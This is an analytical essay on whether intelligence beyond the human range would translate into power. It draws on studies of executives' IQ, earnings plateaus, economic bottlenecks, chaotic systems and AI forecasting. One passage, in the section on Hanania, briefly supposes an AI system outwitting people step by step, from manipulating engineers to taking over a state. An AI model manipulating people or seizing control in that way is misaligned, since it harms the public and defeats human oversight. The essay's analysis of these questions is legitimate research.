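A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The square of 0.25 is about 0.06, so test scores account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the mix. Intelligence helps, but other traits and luck matter much more. If companies chose on test scores alone, the top one in 1,000 would have an average IQ of about 150. The correlation would be 0.32 if the executives were the top one in 100 and 0.21 if they were the top one in 10,000, so the result does not depend much on how rare they are assumed to be.

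But a weak correlation can still mean large differences in individuals' chances. Under the same assumptions, a man one standard deviation above average in intelligence is 2.4 times as likely as an average man to reach the top group. At two standard deviations he is 5.3 times as likely, and at three about 11 times. Each additional standard deviation roughly doubles his chances, with no sign of levelling off. Even at three standard deviations, however, his chance is under 1 per cent, and only about one person in 740 scores that high. Most executives therefore come from the far larger number of people who are merely bright.

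The model produces the executives' modest average score even though its returns to intelligence keep rising, so that average is not evidence of low returns. The Swedish data cannot show whether the model is right at the very top, because the army gave everyone in the top 4 per cent its highest score, 9, whether their IQ was 130 or 160.

Other findings by Adams and colleagues suggest that getting to the top depends mostly on things the army did not measure. More than 60,000 men in their sample had a better combination of cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height than the median head of a large company. Among these men, lower-level managers outnumbered heads of large companies by more than 100 to one, so a preference for careers outside management cannot fully explain why so few reached the top. Heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as the average man, and 9.6 times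 as much after the researchers adjusted for all three traits.

### Whether ability levels off at the top

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) suggests that the link between intelligence and success disappears at high incomes. In Swedish data on 59,000 men, cognitive ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above average. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Prestige showed a similar but weaker pattern. Differences in prestige between jobs such as accountant, doctor, judge and member of parliament were unrelated to cognitive ability (Linköping University, 2023). The University of Amsterdam (2023) cautions that the study covered only men in Sweden and only cognitive skills.

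The Swedish plateau may not exist even in a very similar country. Terviö (2023) repeated the analysis in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, using army test scores and earnings for more than 300,000 Finnish men. The Finnish and Swedish curves were much alike for the lower 90 per cent of earners. Above that, the Swedish curve flattened while the Finnish one steepened. Among the top 1 per cent of Finnish earners, 29 per cent had the highest possible test score, while in Sweden the share with the highest score fell steeply near the top of the earnings distribution.

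Terviö calls the reason for the difference a mystery, but suggests that the two countries may separate wages from investment income differently, or that some future top earners in Sweden may not have tried hard on the test. His paper is a first draft that he labels very preliminary, while the Swedish study appeared in a journal. Still, the Finnish result is a good reason not to treat the plateau as a general fact about labour markets. Neither study provides much evidence about billionaires, most of whose wealth comes from shares rather than wages.

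Even a genuine plateau of this kind would not show that extra intelligence stops raising earnings. The Swedish study measures how clever people are at each level of income, but the returns to intelligence depend on how much people earn at each level of cleverness. The two measures can give quite different results. Suppose 1,000 very clever people each earn £100,000. Another 10,000 people of ordinary ability each earn £40,000, except for a lucky 100 who each earn £1 million. The highest earners are then all of ordinary ability, and the people just below them are all very clever. Yet the people of ordinary ability earn only £49,600 on average, less than half what the very clever earn. When Terviö measured earnings at each level of ability in the Finnish data, they rose with ability throughout the range, and faster near the top.

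Research on how people judge leaders offers another reason to expect a plateau. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued that a leader can be too clever for his followers to understand. In 2017 John Antonakis, Robert House and Simonton tested this idea on a few hundred managers and found that colleagues' ratings of their leadership peaked at an IQ of about 120 and then declined. The ratings measure how colleagues see a leader, which is only part of power. If very clever managers are rated lower because they are hard to understand, they could perhaps learn to explain themselves better or have someone else speak for them.

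Studies of scientific and technical achievement find no such peak. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, led by the psychologists Camilla Benbow and David Lubinski, followed Americans who had scored in the top 1 per cent on mathematics tests as children. Even within this group, higher scorers later earned more doctorates and patents. In Finland, a study of inventors that Terviö cites found that about 7 per cent of men with the highest score on the army's visual reasoning test held patents, compared with less than 1 per cent of men below the median.

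These results do not really conflict, because an inventor mainly has to solve the problem in front of him, while a leader needs other people to go along with him. But the two sources of power are connected, since a ruler whose intelligence does not help him win people over could still gain a great deal from a weapon that his scientists invent.

### What a better chief executive is worth

A chief executive could be well paid without having much effect on the company. In 2008, the economists Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier tried to estimate how much a chief executive's talent affects a company's value. In their model, companies compete for managers, and the most talented end up at the largest firms, where even a slight improvement is worth a lot of money. They inferred the differences in talent between executives from pay and company size. They concluded that replacing the 250th most talented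 chief executive with the most talented one would raise the company's value by only about 0.016 per cent.

For a company worth $100 billion, that is $16 million, which could justify a large salary but would hardly change the company's power. The estimate seems to support sublinear growth, but it comes from a model, not from observing companies that changed leaders. It also concerns talent for running companies, inferred from pay, rather than intelligence alone.

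More importantly, it compares people at the very top of the profession, who are probably very similar to one another. Replacing the 250th fastest sprinter in the world with the fastest would save a fraction of a second over 100 metres, but replacing him with a motorcycle would save much more. The small gap between the 1st and the 250th executive suggests that a company that already has a good executive would gain little by hiring a better one from the market, but it is almost no evidence of what the company would gain from a manager far outside the human range.

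### Why intelligence may matter more for nations

All these studies compare individuals within one society. In *Hive Mind* (2015), the economist Garett Jones argues that intelligence matters much more for nations than for individuals. By his estimates, one extra IQ point goes with about 1 per cent higher wages for an individual, but one extra point in a nation's average goes with about 6 per cent higher income per head. At those rates, a 15-point advantage would go with about 16 per cent higher wages for an individual and about 2.4 times the income per head for a nation.

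One of his explanations is that people in a modern economy depend on one another's work. Suppose ten workers make a product that a single mistake would ruin, and each has a 90 per cent chance of doing his part correctly. They succeed 35 per cent of the time and share the proceeds equally. If one worker improves to 95 per cent, the success rate rises to 37 per cent and he earns about 6 per cent more. If all ten improve, the success rate rises to 60 per cent and each earns about 72 per cent more. A study of one worker at a time would find a small return to skill, even though the return to raising everyone's skill is large. Jones adds that groups with higher scores tend to save more, cooperate more and support better economic policies.

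Patel relies on the same contrast, which would make Putin's or Musk's own IQ the wrong thing to measure. A company that gave every employee a very capable AI assistant would be more like a nation whose average IQ had risen than a firm with a smarter boss.

However, Jones's national figures are much less secure than his individual ones. Test data for many poor countries are thin, and comparing countries' wealth and scores cannot show which causes the other. Wealth pays for schools, nutrition and health care, which can all raise scores. Scores can also change faster than genes do. Terviö reports that the Finnish army's average score rose from 5.05 for men born in 1962 to 5.87 by the mid-1990s, when the army apparently rescaled the test. That is about 6 IQ points in well under a generation. Wealth's effect on scores therefore probably explains part of the sixfold difference between nations and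 individuals, but the factory example is still a sound reason to expect some of the difference to be real.

### Beyond the human range

A superintelligence would lie outside the range of all these data, and the weak relationship among people might become a strong one there. In the model of Swedish executives, which uses a correlation of 0.25, a person ten standard deviations above average in intelligence would have about a 27 per cent chance of reaching the top one in 1,000, compared with 0.07 per cent for an average person. The 27 per cent is an illustration rather than a forecast. A bell curve puts fewer than one person in 10²² that far above average, so ranking real people could not give such a score a meaning, and the chance of reaching the top might level off long before that point. But the example shows that other traits can matter more than intelligence among people simply because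 people differ so little in intelligence.

The usual evidence that intelligence beyond the human range would bring much more power is a comparison between humans and other species, made by Carlsmith and others. In *The Power of Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that humans have no claws or armour, yet have built nuclear weapons and walked on the Moon. Chimpanzees are stronger than humans, but their survival now depends largely on what humans decide. If a fairly small difference between brains produced such a large difference in power, another step of the same kind might too.

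Barak and Edelman reply that humans are much better than chimpanzees at passing on what they have learned, and that this cultural advantage probably matters more than the gap in intelligence between individuals. They say the scientific revolution increased the scale of the economy about 10,000-fold and the distances people can measure in space a trillionfold, even though human brains were roughly the same as those of hunter-gatherers. They suggest that Newton was no cleverer than Archimedes but had more knowledge to build on because he lived later.

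Barak and Edelman support this with an idea from computer science called *universality*. Once a type of computer passes a fairly low threshold of complexity, it can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given enough memory and time. Beyond that threshold, the limit is set by the resources of the whole system rather than the sophistication of each part. They think humans crossed a similar threshold when language developed. If so, AI systems need not surpass humans the way humans surpass chimpanzees, because there may be no second threshold to cross.

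Universality is a weaker reply than it seems, because it concerns what a computer can eventually work out, not how quickly. A very slow universal computer could in principle calculate tomorrow's weather, but the forecast would be useless if it took a century. Speed also matters in a war or a race to market, where finishing second can be as bad as never finishing.

The argument from culture is stronger. Ten-thousandfold growth with unchanged brains is good evidence that a species can gain enormous power without its members becoming cleverer, but it does not show that cleverer members would have added little. Newton's contemporaries had access to much the same books, and very few of them did comparable work. Culture also depends on minds that can absorb it, since a chimpanzee would gain no power from access to a library. Knowledge and intelligence may therefore be complements, like the inputs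 in the rule for joint growth, with each worth more when there is more of the other.

Unlike the hunter-gatherers, today's AI systems start with much of the culture that took humans thousands of years to build, because developers train them on a large part of what people have written. If shared knowledge is what made humans powerful, then the power of AI systems may depend more on how well they pool what they learn than on how clever any one of them is.

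## Separating physical limits from limits that can be moved

A ruler who fails to get what he wants may be up against a law of nature, a shortage of lorries or a stubborn parliament. Greater intelligence is useless against the first and might be decisive against the other two. Four questions, asked in order, sort most cases:

1. What exactly is the limit, given what the actor is trying to achieve?
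2. Does a law of nature set it?
3. If so, how far is present practice from what the law allows?
4. If the limit can move, what would move it, and how long would that take?

A London businesswoman might complain that Sydney is too far away. If she has to be there in person, she is limited by the flight, which takes about 22 hours, though no law of nature requires it to take that long. If she only has to close a deal, she can telephone, and the flight time no longer matters. But if she trades shares against computers in Sydney, the speed of light limits her. A signal following the Earth's surface needs at least 113 milliseconds to get there and back, and a good connection takes about 250, so no invention could make hers much more than twice as fast.

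The answer to the fourth question depends on the actor's deadline. A limit that takes ten years to move is effectively fixed for a general who must win this summer, but not for a company that can wait.

### What holds intelligence back

A useful list of limits comes from Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic. He imagines millions of AI systems, each cleverer than a Nobel prizewinner and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and names five things that would still hold them back:

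- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a vast increase in computing power lets one predict them only slightly further ahead.
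- **Human rules and habits.** Clinical trials must meet legal requirements, and people may not want to change how they live.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Most of the first four limits can be moved. Amodei suggests that researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, build a bigger particle accelerator or persuade governments to simplify trials. He expects other factors to hold intelligence back badly at first, but he expects intelligence to find more and more ways round them later. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable. Amodei mostly claims that getting round them takes time, not that they are permanent, so this is not a strong objection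 to his view.

Human rules constrain some actors much more than others. Amodei assumes a well-behaved AI that would not break laws or harm people to get results. A dictator who writes the laws could skip a drug trial's paperwork, but he would still have to wait years to learn whether the patients survived.

Amodei also suggests how to tell whether a field is short of intelligence or of something else. He thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries, usually new tools or techniques, which are made about once a year, and that more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. He points out that the same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck, and that many came from small projects without massive funding. Many also came later than they could have. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part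 of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

These are good questions to ask of any field, but the answers are less clear than Amodei suggests. Discoveries tend to look overdue in hindsight, and a scientist's repeated success may come from a better laboratory as well as from greater intelligence.

### How far away the physical limits are

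The table compares present practice with what the laws of nature allow. The last row assumes that each operation on a chip has to erase 1,000 bits.

| | Present practice | Physical limit | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal from London to Sydney and back | about 250 milliseconds | 113 milliseconds | about 2 times |
| Energy use, against sunlight reaching Earth | about 20 terawatts | about 170,000 terawatts | about 8,500 times |
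| Energy per operation on an AI chip | 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules | about 240,000 times |

Nobody could use all the sunlight that reaches Earth, since some of it bounces back into space and most of the rest falls on the sea. But solar panels covering 1 per cent of the world's land and turning a fifth of the light into electricity would supply about 50 terawatts (trillion watts), more than double what humanity uses.

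Energy use growing at 3 per cent a year would reach this limit of 170,000 terawatts in about 300 years. At 10 per cent a year, it would take about 95 years.

The figure for chips is based on a 1961 result by the physicist Rolf Landauer. Erasing one bit takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, draws up to 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The energy it uses for one operation would in theory be enough to erase about 240 million bits. An operation erases far fewer bits than that, and if it erases 1,000, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum energy.

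Even that minimum applies only to computers that erase information. A *reversible* computer, which keeps enough information to run its steps backwards, could in principle use less energy, but nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips. Physical laws often limit a method more tightly than they limit the goal, which is why the first question is what the actor is trying to achieve.

### Bottlenecks

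A project usually stops getting faster long before it reaches any of these limits. Suppose a new aircraft takes ten years to develop, with seven spent thinking and three spent building and testing. If thinking becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 3.7 years. If it becomes a hundred times as fast, the project takes 3.07 years. Even if thinking took no time, the project would still take three years, so faster thinking can never make it more than about 3.3 times as fast.

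But the three years may not be fixed. If better planning makes half the tests unnecessary, the minimum falls to a year and a half. If the tests are three independent one-year trials, a company with enough money can run them at the same time and finish in a year. The minimum is fixed only if each test needs the result of the one before and cannot be sped up.

The same reasoning applies to AI systems that design better AI systems. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes a model from 1985 in which each doubling of computing speed halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, so speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time needed for each round of improvement can shrink towards zero.

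But a minimum time per round may not be very reassuring. If no round can take less than three months, the first four doublings take three years and nine months, and after that speed still rises sixteenfold every year until something else stops it. Growth would be finite but far too fast for most governments to keep up with.

### Weak links in an economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea of a bottleneck to a whole economy. In their model, output depends on many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. A bakery with free, instant bookkeeping still has to bake. The formula for total output *Y* is

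Y = (Σ aᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where *Yᵢ* is the amount of each task done, *aᵢ* is its importance and *σ* is the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When *σ* is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. If machines do a task infinitely well, its term in the sum therefore shrinks to zero instead of growing to infinity, and the remaining tasks determine output. If the automated tasks originally made up a share *s* of the economy, output rises by a factor of

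(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table applies this formula to different shares of the economy.

| Share automated with infinite productivity | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 33% (half of all paid work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a *σ* of 0.3, at which unlimited free software would add less than 1 per cent to GDP and automating 95 per cent of the economy would not quite quadruple output. But the results are extremely sensitive to *σ*, and the gains become infinite when it is 1 or above.

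Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only about 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In both cases growth speeds up slowly, because it cannot explode until the last weak links are automated. Jones holds this view even though, as *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) reports, he accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly.

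The paper is preliminary, and its measure of how many tasks each industry has automated comes from asking ChatGPT, a step Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes two objections that are more basic. First, new ideas in the model improve all tasks together, whereas real companies would have a strong incentive to aim their research at the bottlenecks. Second, the model leaves out AI systems that act as workers, which could relieve its main constraint, the slow growth of human labour. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

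The weak-link model is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon make everyone enormously rich. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI could make one actor much more powerful, because power is relative to that of rivals. If two armies are both limited by slow shell production, the one with better plans still gains an advantage.

Causing harm may also require much less than producing wealth. Shutting down a bank may take success at only one task, though building a working one takes success at hundreds. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damaging one link can do great harm to the whole chain. Someone with an AI system that was superhuman only at software could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

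### Matter and politics

In *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that a lack of intelligence is not what limits economic growth today. Growth depends on making real objects, and inventors have to build things, watch them fail and try again. He adds that if China, America and Europe grew at 10 per cent a year, they would soon run out of land, water and energy. "Soon" is an exaggeration for the physical limit on energy, which the calculation above puts 95 years away, but power stations and transmission lines could run short much earlier than sunlight.

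Fukuyama's best example is clean water. An engineer at an AI company suggested that advanced AI would soon be able to supply it to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that everyone already knows what a good water system looks like. Residents do not want to pay more for water, waterworks employees fear losing their jobs to automation, and shopkeepers do not want the streets dug up. The finance minister has other priorities. In many places, armed gangs buy water cheaply, resell it at extortionate prices, and will fight to keep the business. He says a superintelligent machine might understand all this but could not overcome it.

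Answering the four questions confirms that physics does not prevent such a city. A modern desalination plant uses about 3 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, against a theoretical minimum of roughly 1, so there is little room for improvement. But even if the city had to take all its water from the sea, a person's 100 litres a day would need only about 0.3 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a kettle uses in eight minutes. A technique can therefore be close to its physical limit without that limit stopping anyone.

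Fukuyama's obstacles can all be moved, and at least one poor city has moved them. In 1993 the waterworks in Phnom Penh, Cambodia's capital, lost about 72 per cent of its water to leaks, theft and unpaid use. Its new director, Ek Sonn Chan, installed meters and made even powerful customers pay, and by 2008 the loss was about 6 per cent. Ek needed government backing and foreign money rather than superhuman intelligence, which partly supports Fukuyama. But his success counts against Fukuyama's claim that a good plan cannot overcome such opposition. Somebody had to work out whom to confront and in what order, and intelligence, as defined here, can help with that.

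The water example also shows why a claim about a limit needs to say whom it limits. An AI system with no police and no budget could do little more about an armed gang than give advice, while a president who took that advice could send in the army.

### Limits on intelligence itself

Intelligence may also run into a ceiling of its own. Ord lists six places where the improvement of AI systems might stop:

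- **Perfect reasoning.** Even the best possible reasoner would have to run experiments and could lose an unfair game.
- **Resources.** The solar system has only one star, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **Method.** The best possible neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI, may make poor use of its computing power.
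- **Training data.** Some skills may be missing from anything a developer can collect.
- **The starting system.** Flaws in the first AI system may stall the process before any of the others do.

Only the first two are close to being physical limits. A new kind of chip, a different method or better data could move the rest, but AI development might still stall at one of them for years. Ord points out that people often assume self-improving AI would stop only at perfect reasoning.

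The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that perfect reasoning may not be much better than human reasoning. In March 2026 posts quoted on Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion, he describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since further polishing hardly matters once the ball is nearly round. In earlier work that Ord describes, Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new abilities from inputs such as data and computing power.

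Estimating how often a bent coin lands heads shows why there must be a bound. Someone who tosses the coin 100 times and uses the share of heads as their estimate will typically be wrong by about 5 percentage points. A superintelligence with only those tosses as evidence could not reliably do much better. It would need 400 tosses to halve the error.

But knowing that a bound exists settles little unless we can also answer the third question, how far away it is. A learner at 80 per cent of the best possible ratio can improve its ratio by only a quarter, while one at 1 per cent can improve a hundredfold. Chollet concedes that clever people are not quite at the bound, but the posts include no measurement of the gap.

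In some fields, people are clearly far below the maximum. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the best chess program of 2016 would take about 94 per cent of the points against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, judging by their ratings. Smith reports that an AI model has disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. He suggests that people may be much nearer the maximum at everyday judgement, such as choosing where to have lunch.

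Chollet accepts that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but says people can mostly get these from external tools. Smith doubts this, because people who work together have to compress what they know into words. His example is Zeiss, a German company whose mirrors for chipmaking machines are so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Nobody at Zeiss knows the whole method, which consists of many small tricks spread among its employees. An AI system fed by sensors throughout a factory might piece together such a method without being any cleverer than the staff. Power could therefore keep growing after intelligence, in Chollet's sense, had stopped growing.

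### The argument from computational complexity

Another argument for a ceiling comes from *computational complexity*, the study of how quickly problems become harder to solve as they grow. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. If each extra city doubled the work, a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more cities in the same time. According to the argument, most important problems are like this, so a superintelligence would solve only slightly larger ones than people can, gain slightly larger rewards and change the world very little.

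Gwern replies that the premises fail. The steep growth in difficulty usually applies to finding the perfect answer in the worst case, which hardly anybody needs. By 2007, programs had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. An actor can also change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on the floor for a warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way. The theory also doesn't measure one solver against another, since two can face the same steep curve while one works a million times as fast.

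Heylighen makes a more recent version of the argument. Real goals involve many variables that affect one another, so there are too many possible outcomes for any computer we could build to evaluate them all. He is right, but human rulers and companies can't evaluate them all either, and to win a contest, an actor only has to choose better than its rivals. Complexity rules out omniscience, but we can infer almost nothing from it about the size of the gap between two imperfect competitors.

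### Misjudging a limit

People often mistake the limits of current technology for laws of nature. In October 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years to develop. The Wright brothers flew about ten weeks later. Birds had already shown that no law of nature prevents heavy things from flying, so the open question was how soon somebody could build a light enough engine and control the machine in the air. A sceptic who says that an AI system can never do something should be able to name the law of nature that doing it would break.

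Enthusiasts tend to make the opposite mistake and assume that whatever physics allows will happen soon. Physics allows power from nuclear fusion, since the Sun runs on it, but more than seventy years of research have not yet produced a commercial fusion plant. Amodei mentions supersonic flight as a technology that worked well but had much less impact than it could have, because of regulations or misplaced fears. Anyone who expects superintelligence to remove a limit quickly should be able to list the steps, say who could block each one, and add up the shortest time each would take.

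## Testing whether people and events can be predicted and steered

Many of the limits on a ruler or a company come from other people. A general has to guess what the enemy will do, a finance minister how investors will react to a budget, and both need other people to cooperate. Power over people therefore depends on foresight and persuasion. Sceptics argue that intelligence soon stops helping with either, because events depend on accidents that nobody can foresee and because people can refuse to do what they don't want to.

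### Chaos and pinball

A system is *chaotic* when small errors in measuring it grow exponentially, so forecasts soon become useless. Heninger (2023) gives an example in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for the research group AI Impacts. Three round disks of radius *R* = 2 centimetres stand in a triangle, with gaps of *L* = 5 centimetres between them. A ball rolls without friction and bounces perfectly, and the player wants to keep it among the disks for as long as possible.

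Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at slightly different angles and leave in slightly different directions. By the time they reach the next disk, the distance between them is at least

(2*L* / *R*) × *d* = 5*d*

After 12 bounces, the distance has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, has become 2.4 centimetres. That is more than a disk's radius, so one ball could hit the next disk in the centre while the other missed it. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from aiming the ball much more precisely than an atom's width, so even a superintelligence could not predict its path any further.

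The factor of five is a minimum because it doesn't account for the two paths already spreading apart when they reach the second disk. For a ball bouncing straight back and forth between two disks, a full calculation gives a factor of about 6.9, so the forecast fails after about ten bounces instead of twelve. The correction slightly strengthens Heninger's conclusion.

Better measurement helps only a little. If the error grows fivefold with each bounce, a player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after about three bounces. Making the placement a million times more precise, to within the width of an atom, extends that to about twelve. The number of bounces a player can predict grows with the logarithm of precision until it reaches a physical limit.

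Nobody has measured a comparable factor for politics, so the example proves only that some systems are impossible for any forecaster to predict. We need data to find out how far ahead someone could predict a war or an election.

### Controlling without predicting

People can play pinball well even though nobody can predict the ball for long. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up ramps that bring it back to them, so it spends little time in the chaotic part of the table. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* argues that control usually works this way. Similarly, a thermostat keeps a house at 20°C without a weather forecast.

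A player can control the ball even among the disks. Suppose the player can see the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it back on course after every bounce. The error grows to half a millimetre before the next nudge, which brings it back to a tenth. The player can keep the ball bouncing forever, despite being unable to predict its path more than about three bounces ahead. This is the best reply to the argument from chaos, because a ruler who wants to get his way doesn't need to know the future in detail.

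An actor can steer events through small corrections only if it can influence them, can do so often enough, and knows which way each correction will push them. A president meets the first condition far better than an AI system that can only give advice. Rivals make control harder because they can undo each correction by pushing the other way. An actor who notices changes and responds faster than its rivals then has an advantage, even if nobody can see far ahead.

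### The planning horizon

Barak and Edelman make a similar argument about strategy. They argue that in a complex situation, uncertainty grows the further ahead one looks, until even the best model does no better than a simple rule of thumb. For example, sophisticated weather models are much more accurate than simple ones over a few days, but later lose that advantage. They conclude that superior reasoning helps most with short- and medium-term plans and much less with plans that take years.

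A simple model illustrates how unforeseeable events can shrink the advantage of intelligence in longer-range predictions. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each month that such an event overturns the situation. Until that happens, a brilliant analyst's predictions are always right and an ordinary analyst's are right 80 per cent of the time. Afterwards, both can only guess and are right half the time. The brilliant analyst's advantage is 18 percentage points for predictions a month ahead, about 6 points for a year ahead and less than half a point for three years ahead.

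But few leaders have to commit to a three-year plan on the first day. If both analysts make a new one-month forecast every month, the brilliant analyst keeps the 18-point advantage throughout. Over three years, the brilliant analyst is right about 34 times out of 36, and the ordinary one about 28 times. The horizon argument is therefore strong against elaborate secret plans but rather weak against an actor who makes many short-term decisions well.

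Barak and Edelman also compare a company whose human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers with a company run entirely by AI. An AI adviser can recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this will increase market share, and the human can check that reasoning. An AI chief executive would be worth having mainly if it could find strategies too complicated to explain, like a chess sacrifice that a player can justify only by examining thousands of possible replies. Barak and Edelman doubt that a board would blindly follow such a strategy for the years it would take to show any benefit, and they see little evidence that such strategies work in a world as unpredictable as ours. They admit they cannot rule out an AI with superhuman gut feeling.

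They also point out that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, so a human could often use an AI system's discovery even if they couldn't have made it themselves. This is a good reason to think that an all-AI company would not easily beat a company whose human boss has AI help. But the all-AI company might win where decisions must be made in seconds, because the human couldn't check each recommendation and still keep up.

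The comparison also suggests that a dictator could get most of the benefit of AI without giving it control. Barak and Edelman compare AI with humans who have AI, and say little about the gap between those humans and everyone else.

Research on forecasters tests the horizon argument more directly than the Swedish data on who gets the top jobs. According to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. In the pinball example, even predicting four times as far ahead required a millionfold improvement in precision. Political and economic events therefore seem much less chaotic than pinball, at least over the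 first year, and better forecasting can extend the horizon considerably.

### Problems that are too easy or too hard

In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, Hanania (2023) gives another reason to expect diminishing returns. He argues, with what he calls fairly low confidence, that extra intelligence is useless for very easy or very hard problems. Once someone understands why 5 × 5 is 25, being cleverer does not help. On a hard problem, such as how America could bring democracy to China, he thinks a person with an IQ of 120 would have more sensible ideas than one with an IQ of 80, but he is not sure that an IQ of 160 would add anything. He also thinks no amount of intelligence could make Xi Jinping resign, move to America and dream of playing football for the Kansas City Chiefs.

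Hanania suspects that most problems are of these two kinds, and that people pay too much attention to the few in between because those are the ones where some humans succeed and others fail. The division is useful, but it is hard to tell from human performance which problems are too hard for everyone, since a plateau can easily be mistaken for a limit. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, gives the example of predicting the shapes of proteins, where humans had levelled off at about 40 per cent accuracy before the AI program AlphaFold reached about 90.

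Which problems are in each group also matters more than how many there are. A ruler who can solve one problem that his enemies cannot, such as breaking the other side's codes, may gain a great deal of power. The goal in the Xi example is impossible partly because it is so specific. Someone who only wanted China to lower a tariff would have many ways to try.

Hanania also argues that a country is harder to simulate than chess. A chess program can improve by playing itself because the simulated game is the real game. But a model of a country has to be tested against the real country, which requires some control over it. The number of relationships to model also grows faster than the number of people. Three guests at a party form three pairs, while six form 15.

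An AI system might not need a complete model if it could outwit people one step at a time. Hanania replies that each step would be harder than the last, since manipulating a few engineers is much easier than taking over a state, and that the delay would give humans and rival AI systems time to respond. This reply is sensible for a system that starts with nothing, but it applies much less to a president, who has already completed most of the steps.

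### AI in forecasting tournaments

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They argue that most of the remaining error is irreducible because the events are partly random, and that good human forecasters are already close to this limit. They concede that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as overconfidence.

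At first the results supported them. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, professional forecasters beat AI systems in all four quarterly comparisons from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the AI systems trailed by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points. Only the 8.9-point gap could plausibly be due to chance. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professionals were still ahead, but projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

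Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters using the *Brier score*. This is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best AI model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the best of these systems, built by the company Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed about 41 per cent of the time.

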